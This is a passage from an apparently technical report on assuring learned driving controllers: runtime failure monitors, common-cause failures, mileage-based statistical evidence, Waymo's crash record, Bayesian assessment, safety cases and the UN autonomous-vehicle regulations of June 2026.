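Developers can also try to detect when the network is likely to fail and switch to the fallback. One common type of monitor compares the current input, or the internal activity it produces, with examples from training or successful runs. It assigns a higher score when the resemblance is weaker and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

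Suppose engineers record the highest score that a detector of unfamiliar conditions gives in each of 99 successful runs. If they set the alarm threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores, the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is at most 5%. This holds however complicated the network is, but only if the new run happens under the same conditions as the old ones. In unfamiliar conditions, which the detector is meant to identify, the false-alarm rate may exceed 5%.

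*MOON* (2026) measured how much this matters for software that follows written directions through simulated buildings. Using new routes in familiar buildings, its developers set the alarm threshold to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In unfamiliar buildings, the rate was only slightly higher, at 13%, but the monitor also gave no alarm in 43.7% of the runs that failed.

An unusual input doesn't always lead to a failure. For example, a car can pass a brightly painted bus without difficulty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore combined two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for how much the robot's proposed actions varied. A monitor that required both scores to be high still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than one that required only one high score. The paper recommends the second monitor, which is more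 sensitive, if a failure could injure someone.

Other monitors use features inside the controller. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) built some for the robot model π0.5 and tested them on 77 failed and 88 successful runs in simulation. One had a false-alarm rate of 1% and an AUROC of 0.976. The AUROC means that a randomly chosen failed run would score higher than a randomly chosen successful run 97.6% of the time.

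The monitors performed less well on a real robot. On a task with a stove, the best monitor detected 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and gave one false alarm in 8 successful runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is under 1% to about 53%. On a task with two cups, the monitor detected all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first, because those four runs ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognize.

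A false-alarm rate of 1% could be too high for a car. If each hour of driving had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the car would make a needless emergency stop every 100 hours on average. That rate was high enough to rule out the controller in the earlier handover example.

An alarm is also useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for testing monitors together with the interventions they trigger, and the results from MOON show why. After an alarm, the software discarded part of what it had stored about its route and tried to recover. This rescued about 164 runs that would have failed but spoiled about 68 that would have succeeded. The trade was worthwhile in a simulated building, where an agent can get lost without hurting anyone. In a car, the harm from each kind of error would matter more than the number of runs.

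Monitors can also raise the alarm too late. The alarms in MOON typically came 13 steps after the software had started to go wrong, and a similar delay would make an alarm useless to a car that has two seconds to stop. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tries to limit both false alarms and failures that the monitor doesn't detect early enough. That seems a better target than overall accuracy, because a warning that comes too late for the car to brake safely is no better than no warning.

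### Failures that disable the monitor too

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of such errors. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is

1/10,000 × 0.01 = 1 in a million hours

But a single cause can make both fail. Thick fog might hide a lorry from the controller and the monitor alike. Suppose 10% of the controller's errors have causes that also blind the monitor, and the monitor still misses 1% of the rest:

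share missed = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

combined rate = 1/10,000 × 0.109 ≈ 11 in a million hours

The system is about 11 times more dangerous than the first calculation suggests.

| Controller errors that also blind the monitor | Dangerous failures per million hours | If the monitor caught every other error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 51 | 50 |

Once common causes are at all frequent, improving the monitor's performance in ordinary conditions barely helps. With a 10% overlap, a monitor that caught every other error would reduce the rate only from 11 to 10. Halving the overlap would reduce it more.

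Engineers can easily overlook the overlap between the controller's failures and the monitor's, because tests with artificial errors may show only the 1% miss rate. If they feed random steering commands to a car in good weather, the car's sensors will work perfectly. They need to test the monitor on situations in which the real controller fails. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of those, they would need about 300 varied failures without a miss. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 3 million hours of driving, so most of the failures have to come from simulation. The simulator must then reproduce fog and glare realistically for both the controller and the monitor.

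According to GURU, experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants shows that the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. In a car, a radar-based monitor is more independent of a camera-based controller than a second camera network, especially one trained on the same recordings. Systems with different sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or rely on the same incorrect map.

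A monitor that reads the controller's own activity is especially exposed to this problem. It may work well when the network's activity is unusual or inconsistent, but if the network has failed to encode a pedestrian, its activity may look as it would on an empty road. Such a monitor can help, but the main safeguard should have its own sensor and method.

A fallback can also cause harm, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Verifying only that the car pulled over correctly would not have prevented this.

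### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), would apply this kind of proof to AI systems in general. It describes systems with three components: a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be a probability. "World model" here means an explicit description that engineers use for the proof, rather than a representation that a neural network has learned.

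RSS is a small example of the same idea. Its specification is that the car must not cause a collision, its world model contains the limits on braking, acceleration and response time, and its proof is the formula for the safe distance. The warehouse robot's monitor is an even simpler example.

The main objection is that somebody has to validate the world model. A proof shows only what would happen if the model were correct, so the overall risk also depends on how often it is wrong:

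chance of harm ≤ p + q

Here p is the chance of harm that the verifier has proved within the model, and q is the chance that events depart from the model. If p is one in a billion per hour and q is one in 100,000, the overall guarantee is about one in 100,000. Reducing p to one in a trillion with a better verifier would barely improve that guarantee.

The proposal partly accounts for this. Its model of the world needs only enough detail for the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. For example, the model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, rather than predict her exact path. But the car in the earlier stopping example took 2.8 seconds to stop from 15 m/s, and in that time she could cover 8.4 metres. To keep the guarantee, the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. If the model limited her to a walking pace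 of 1.4 m/s, the distance would fall to about 4 metres, but the guarantee would no longer cover a child who runs.

An explicit world model still has advantages over a network that nobody can read. Engineers can criticize its assumptions one by one, compare them with measurements, and reuse the model after retraining the controller. The approach is most promising where people control the surroundings, as in a fenced-off warehouse, or understand the physics well, as with aircraft in flight. On a city street, the hard part is finding out how often people and weather depart from the model. A verifier cannot calculate q, so engineers have to estimate it from what happens in use.

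## Estimating the failure rate from operating experience

A fleet's driving record includes every crash, even those with causes that engineers never listed as hazards. How well the record can substitute for understanding the network depends on how many miles the fleet must drive to show that dangerous failures are rare enough.

### Three divided by the target rate

Suppose a car has the same small chance λ of causing a death in every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

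P = (1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

A clean record is persuasive if a car that missed the target would probably have spoiled it. At 95% confidence, a car that only just misses the target should have a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

So the fleet has to drive without a failure for about three times the target average distance between failures. The same rule gave the earlier figure of 3,000 test cases to support a limit of one missed pedestrian in 1,000.

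In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven.

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

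Those 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better would take about 5 billion miles by RAND's calculation, because the difference is small and both groups will have deaths to compare. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the Gaussian distribution RAND used for this calculation is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes limits designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

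### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The rule then requires 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that failure-free testing alone cannot establish such rates in a feasible time.

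Testing can still take impractically long if engineers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. But each remaining fault is rarer than the last and takes longer to find. If the trends continued, finding the last fault that had to be repaired would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

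Carmakers have a similar statistic, the number of times per mile that a safety driver takes over from the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers the trend in this rate useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

A clean operating record can therefore never provide most of the evidence that an airliner's control system is safe. The rest has to come from a design that people can check, which is where a learned controller is weakest. A car's failure rate does not need to be nearly as low, and one company now has a record long enough to test the use of operating experience as evidence.

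### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
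|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human figures, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo used police crash records and estimates of distance driven from the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

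Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashed once in 100 miles would be as safe as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raised its figure for human drivers' injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's cars still had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo made no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injuries.

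The figure for serious injuries is the least stable, because it depends on three crashes. Waymo relies on police reports to classify them and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Deaths are still too few to compare. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, and even with no deaths, the distance would be slightly short of the 275 million miles required. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately and accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced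 the other driver.

### Outside checks

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened with the automation off, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

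Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures, so it checked the crashes more thoroughly than the miles.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

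### Empty cars, average drivers and remote help

A driverless car often travels with nobody inside, so a crash can injure fewer people. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used crashes from all the companies that report them. Someone was hurt in 13.8% of crashes involving an empty driverless car, 43.8% of those involving a driverless car with passengers, and 65.6% of human drivers' crashes. Jang estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven cars.

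Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The airbag figure is the better reply because it shows almost the same reduction. We can also roughly adjust the injury figure. If empty cars had injured people as often as occupied ones in Jang's sample, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. Applying that ratio raises Waymo's 183 to about 285, still 72% below the human benchmark. Empty cars therefore explain part of the difference, but not most of it.

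The average human driver is too easy a standard, for the reasons given earlier. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody has reliable figures for how far they travel. The comparison with the newest cars helps, although some of their drivers are drunk too. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 15% of the average human rate. Waymo's record would therefore fail to beat that of sober drivers in modern cars only if they had serious crashes less than about 15% as often as the average driver. That seems unlikely, but it is hard to rule out without the mileage figures.

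Driverless cars can also send requests for help to remote staff in uncertain situations. Waymo describes this help as extra information for the car, and says an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. The crash count is still correct, but it reflects the combined performance of the cars, maps, maintenance and remote staff, so a company that bought only the driving network could not claim the same record.

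Cautious cars may also brake abruptly and get hit from behind. Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes, with 48% fewer injury crashes of this kind compared with 96% fewer at intersections. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two were equally common. Driverless cars may rarely hit the vehicle in front, or they may be hit unusually often. Jang looked for signs of the second explanation in how the cars were moving at impact and found none. Waymo's total includes these crashes whichever explanation is right.

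Towing is a misleading measure of crash severity in the federal data, because operators tow automated cars that cannot resume driving by themselves as well as those that are damaged. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car needed towing and 159 after which only the other vehicle did, but this difference does not show that the automated cars suffered more damage.

Companies must report crashes but not how many miles their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS notes that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A company with a bad record has little reason to publish it. Waymo's success is therefore evidence that a driverless service can be safe, but only weak evidence about whether a competitor's is.

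### Software updates

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. Waymo argues that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that studies of automatic braking even combine different manufacturers. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far. But the combined record may not show whether the next version is safe to release, because retraining can introduce a shortcut that earlier versions lacked.

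Human drivers in these cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show that a new version is better than that, the fleet needs

3 / 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

without a serious crash. Waymo reported in June 2026 that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so this would take about three and a half weeks. But showing that the new version is as good as the overall record, with its three serious crashes, would take about 270 million clean miles, or more than a year. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes, the fleet would still have only one every seven or eight weeks, and the problem could easily pass for bad luck. Minor crashes and near misses occur more often and would reveal some bad updates sooner, provided that they have the same causes as the serious crashes.

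### New cities and rare conditions

When Waymo first reported results for Atlanta, a typical human driver covering the same distance would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, and Waymo had none. The chance of an average driver achieving the same result is

e^(−1.2) ≈ 30%

By the end of June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and the chance had fallen to 15%. The published reduction for Atlanta is 100%, but this does not yet show that the car avoids serious crashes there better than an average driver. Waymo (2025) had earlier excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from the comparison because it had driven too few miles in them.

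Conditions within a city can be just as poorly covered. Suppose that thick fog makes up 0.1% of a fleet's driving, a figure invented for this example. Out of 271.3 million miles, only about 271,000 would then be in fog. If none of them included a serious crash, the 95% upper bound in fog would be

3 / 271,000 ≈ 1 crash per 90,000 miles

The average human driver in Waymo's cities has a serious crash about every 4.7 million miles. The car's excellent overall record is therefore consistent with a serious crash rate in fog about 50 times the human average. The same calculation isn't possible for snow because none of the five areas gets much of it.

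The zero-failure rule also assumes that failures are independent. In the earlier example of the fleet with a bad map update, every car had the same fault, but it did not show up in 3.65 million failure-free car-days.

### Simulated miles

Simulation can produce fog, snow and near misses on demand, but it tests only what the simulator reproduces. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the planning software the true position of every object and the true state of every traffic light, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by errors in the cameras or the perception network.

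A simulator that produces realistic images can still share the network's blind spots. If its designers model pedestrians on the recordings that trained the network, and nobody in those recordings is lying in the road, both the simulator and the network will have been built without an example of such a person. Suppose the car fails once per million miles on the road, and 10% of those failures have causes that the simulator lacks. No matter how many miles the car drives in simulation without failing, it could still fail from those causes once per 10 million road miles.

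Engineers can check a simulator by recreating situations the fleet has already met and comparing the results. This gives good evidence about those situations but weaker evidence about unrecorded ones, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule uses only the driving record, so a developer gets no credit for proving, for example, that a simple monitor works. Bayesian inference can include such evidence. It starts with a "prior", a probability for each possible failure rate before the driving begins, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But if the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior.

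In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, she is 90% confident that a car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which would make it a hundred times safer than human drivers. She might base this on the verification of the car's safety monitor and on how similar systems have performed. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with her statement gives the least confidence in the car.

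When the record is clean, this worst case has only two possible failure rates. It places her 90% exactly at the engineering goal, ε, and the other 10% just above the rate p that she wants to rule out, because a car that barely misses the requirement is the hardest to expose by driving. Writing θ for her prior confidence, her confidence after n clean miles is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

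To reach 95%, the car needs

n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

With p set at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives the following distances.

| Confidence before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

RAND's 275 million miles is close to the result for an assessor who starts with even odds, but the two 95% figures mean different things. RAND's means that a car worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the car meets the target, given its clean record and what the assessor believed beforehand.

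Good prior evidence can therefore replace about 200 million miles of driving, but only if it justifies 90% confidence. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it uses her 90% figure without testing it. A developer with a product to sell might reach that figure too easily, so someone else should check the basis for it.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires many more miles when there have been deaths. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, 43 people die while the car is driving, and the assessor wants to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles, and conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion. Even a record without failures cannot show that the failure rate is below the assessor's original goal, ε, because she has given no reason to believe the rate is lower.

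The same method can estimate how much of a record carries over to a new city or software version. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the change has not made it more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If she is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed in total. The requirement is higher, even though she has more evidence than when she started, because she had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but has only an 80% belief that the new one is no worse. If she can justify 90% confidence in the new version by itself, perhaps by verifying its monitor again, she could start afresh and need only 69 million.

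These calculations need good records of what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either allow a car's plan or intervene. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log would record only four failures, without showing how many were missed dangers. They prove that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can be dangerously optimistic about the software. A detailed log is hard to produce because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to use a simulator to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

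### What an inspection is worth in miles

Inspecting the network is another source of prior evidence, and the same arithmetic can express its value in miles. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a controller has a hidden shortcut that makes it fail dangerously once per million miles. If it has no such shortcut, it fails once per 100 million miles. After n miles without a failure, the odds that it has the shortcut are

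odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × e^(−(1/1,000,000 − 1/100,000,000) × n)

The developer wants to reduce the probability from 10% to 0.1%, which means odds of 1 to 999.

n = ln(999 / 9) / 0.00000099 ≈ 4.8 million miles

Now suppose that inspectors examine the network before it drives. They catch 80% of such shortcuts and raise a false alarm for 5% of sound networks. If they find nothing, the odds fall by a factor of

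0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

This lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to about 2.3%. The car then needs about 3.2 million clean miles to reach 0.1%, which is 1.6 million fewer than it would need without the inspection. A higher detection rate would reduce the required mileage further.

| Share of shortcuts that inspectors catch | Miles saved by a clean inspection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 million |
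| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 95% | 3.0 million |
| 99% | 4.6 million |

Saving 1.6 million miles of test driving means less exposure of people to a controller that might have the shortcut. It would save a fleet as large as Waymo's less than three days, but a new company with twenty cars far longer. The saving also grows as failures get rarer. If both failure rates were a hundred times lower, the developer would need about 480 million clean miles, and the same inspection would save about 160 million, or nine months of driving even for Waymo. Inspection is therefore most useful for the rare, severe failures that take longest to appear in a driving record, if the inspectors can still find them.

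If the inspectors report a shortcut, the probability that it exists rises from 10% to 64%. The developer should then test for it in simulation or on a closed track rather than wait for it to appear in fleet operation.

The calculation also assumes that the car encounters the condition that triggers the shortcut. Suppose the network recognizes stop signs by their red edges and fails only when snow covers those edges. In Phoenix, a car with this shortcut and a car without it would have equally good records. The exponential term in the odds would stay at 1, so the probability of the shortcut would still be 10% after 4.8 million clean miles, and more driving there would not change it.

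A clean inspection could still lower the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 2.3%, because inspectors can find the shortcut without waiting for snow. This assumes they catch 80% of shortcuts of this kind, a rate developers would have to measure by planting defects. If inspectors caught only 20%, a clean inspection would lower the probability only to 8.6%, and the developer would still need to test the car with snow-covered signs before letting it drive in a colder city.

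## Building the safety case and submitting it to a regulator

A regulator who has to approve a robotaxi cannot repeat all the developer's inspections, proofs and test drives, so the developer submits a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, distinguishes the evidence from the "safety argument", the explanation of why the evidence is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is safe. Without that argument, the regulator would have to guess why each test result mattered.

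### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car yields to pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings". Evidence is something a reviewer can examine, such as a log of 3,000 simulated crossings. The argument explains why success in those simulations supports the claim about real streets. Developers divide large claims into smaller ones until they have evidence for each.

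A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can contradict the claim (the car hit a jaywalker last week), discredit the evidence (the log omits runs in which the simulator crashed) or show that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim (every simulated pedestrian stood upright). The third kind is the easiest to overlook, because the claim and the test results can both look correct. For each defeater, the developer can find evidence against it, narrow the claim, or record it as a remaining doubt.

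UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organization UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Its main author was Koopman, who had said that nobody knows how to write requirements for machine learning. The developer chooses the design, the tests and the acceptable level of risk, but the case must address the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes. Such a list might have prompted Uber's designers to consider jaywalkers. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and "safety performance indicators", measurements taken in operation to show whether a claim still holds.

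In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a more detailed method for the learned part of a system. It has six stages, and the developer writes a piece of the safety case at each one.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer would argue for the pedestrian claim |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which part of the car's safety depends on the network |
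| Requirements | The network must locate her within 1 m by the time the car is 23 m away |
| Data | The recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and include people crossing at night |
| Training | The choice of network and training method was sensible |
| Verification | The network meets the requirement on data that its trainers never used |
| Deployment | It still works in the car, with real sensors and a response to bad inputs |

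AMLAS suits a network with one defined job, such as detecting pedestrians. An end-to-end model has no separate part for that job, so the developer would have to apply the requirement to the car's path or to a quantity that a probe can read. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote AMLAS for networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after release, so it does not cover trial-and-error learning.

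### Yielding outside marked crossings

Suppose a developer wants approval for a robotaxi on dry city streets at up to 15 m/s. One branch of its safety case has the claim:

*The car fails to yield to a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crossing at most once per 100,000 hours.*

The car meets such a pedestrian about once every ten hours, so it must fail in no more than one encounter in 10,000. The developer argues that the controller misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 and that a separate monitor catches at least 90% of those misses. All the results below are invented.

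| Evidence | Result | What it supports | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A probe finds the pedestrian's future position in time, and changing that position in the network makes the simulated car brake | The car reacts to her path, with or without a crosswalk | The inspectors found only 14 of 20 planted defects |
| Testing | No misses in 3,000 varied simulated crossings | The controller misses at most 1 in 1,000 | The simulator may lack whatever would cause a miss |
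| Monitoring | A lidar-based monitor brakes in all 30 cases in which the controller misses someone | The monitor catches at least 90% of misses | The 30 misses may differ from those on the road |
| Field data | No misses in 300 encounters over 3,000 supervised hours | The controller misses at most 1 in 100 on real streets | This is ten times weaker than the claim needs |

The inspection result addresses a defeater, the possibility that the car passed the simulations by relying on a shortcut, such as the presence of parked vans. If the car brakes when engineers change only the network's encoding of the pedestrian's path, it is less likely to be relying on a shortcut. But the inspectors' detection rate is so uncertain that they might miss more than half of such shortcuts.

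The current controller missed nobody in 3,000 simulated crossings, so the engineers had to take the 30 misses used to test the monitor from older versions and from conditions outside the operational design domain, such as heavy rain. If the current version fails for a new reason, such as ignoring anyone pushing a bicycle, nobody will have tested the monitor on that failure.

Both limits have 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of the two procedures has produced a wrong limit could be as high as 10%, so the developer can report only 90% confidence in the combined claim. The problem gets worse in a full safety case. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of 20 claims that must all be true, and any errors are independent, she should be only

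0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

sure of the whole. Developers can reduce this problem by finding several independent kinds of evidence for the same claim, so that one mistake doesn't bring it down.

The field data are the weakest part of this branch. The safety driver may have taken over before some encounters became difficult, and the developer has to rerun each of those in simulation to find out what the car would have done. To support a miss rate of one in 1,000 from driving alone, the developer needs about 3,000 encounters, or 30,000 hours of driving. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day could cover that in a month. A reviewer should probably ask for that month of driving before approving driverless use, because until then the case relies on the simulator to support a miss rate ten times lower than the field data can.

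Finally, the developer should choose an indicator that would show if the claim is failing after release. The share of encounters with jaywalkers in which the monitor had to brake is a better indicator than collisions, which would be too rare. That share should rise before anyone gets hurt, although it won't reveal pedestrians that both systems missed.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, as reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries admit cars to the market in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. About 60 countries recognize one another's approvals, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation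 Standards on Automated Driving* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar requirements and is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation does not bind carmakers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is supposed to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to explain in writing if it finds it can't.

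Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, which sets out procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check this system. The manufacturer must then submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

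A manufacturer that uses simulation must also show that the simulator is credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers in the United States, complained that the January draft extended to the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation, and asked regulators to concentrate on whether the simulator's outputs are reliable. Comparing simulated drives with real ones does seem a better test than checking staff qualifications. But reliability is hard to show for events that nobody has recorded, and for those events the skill of the people who built the simulator is part of the little evidence available.

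Authorities can choose to run their own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let them test in simulation as well, and inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Manufacturers would judge their test coverage by environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and the guidance states that none of these is enough alone. It also calls for other road users in tests to show a broad range of real behaviour, which ought to include pedestrians crossing the road away from marked crossings.

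After release, manufacturers must report serious events quickly and broader trends periodically. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organization, wants reports to include miles driven. The Alliance objects that counting every crash in which a vehicle needs towing would include crashes that cause only minor damage to sensors, and Jang's findings on towing support this objection.

### Competent, careful and hard to measure

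The regulations require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but set no strict numerical target. This is a better standard than the average driver. However, the Alliance and Consumer Reports, which disagree about much else, both point out that the text doesn't explain how to measure it. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer explains how it has applied the standard, and no approach counts as better than another. The manufacturer therefore chooses its own measure, and the authority has to decide whether that choice is fair.

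Other requirements in the January draft are absolute. The car's driving "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance considers unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The draft also requires the car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. This rule would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco, but, as the Alliance points out, help may take a long time to arrive in some places.

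The texts also have gaps. A British paper of September 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, as well as instructions that match no requirement. The European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and indicators that warn of crashes before they happen. In one test of such indicators on recorded human driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. This result is encouraging for rear-end crashes, but the indicator is probably less useful for predicting collisions with pedestrians who step off a kerb.

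### Whether anyone must explain how the car decides

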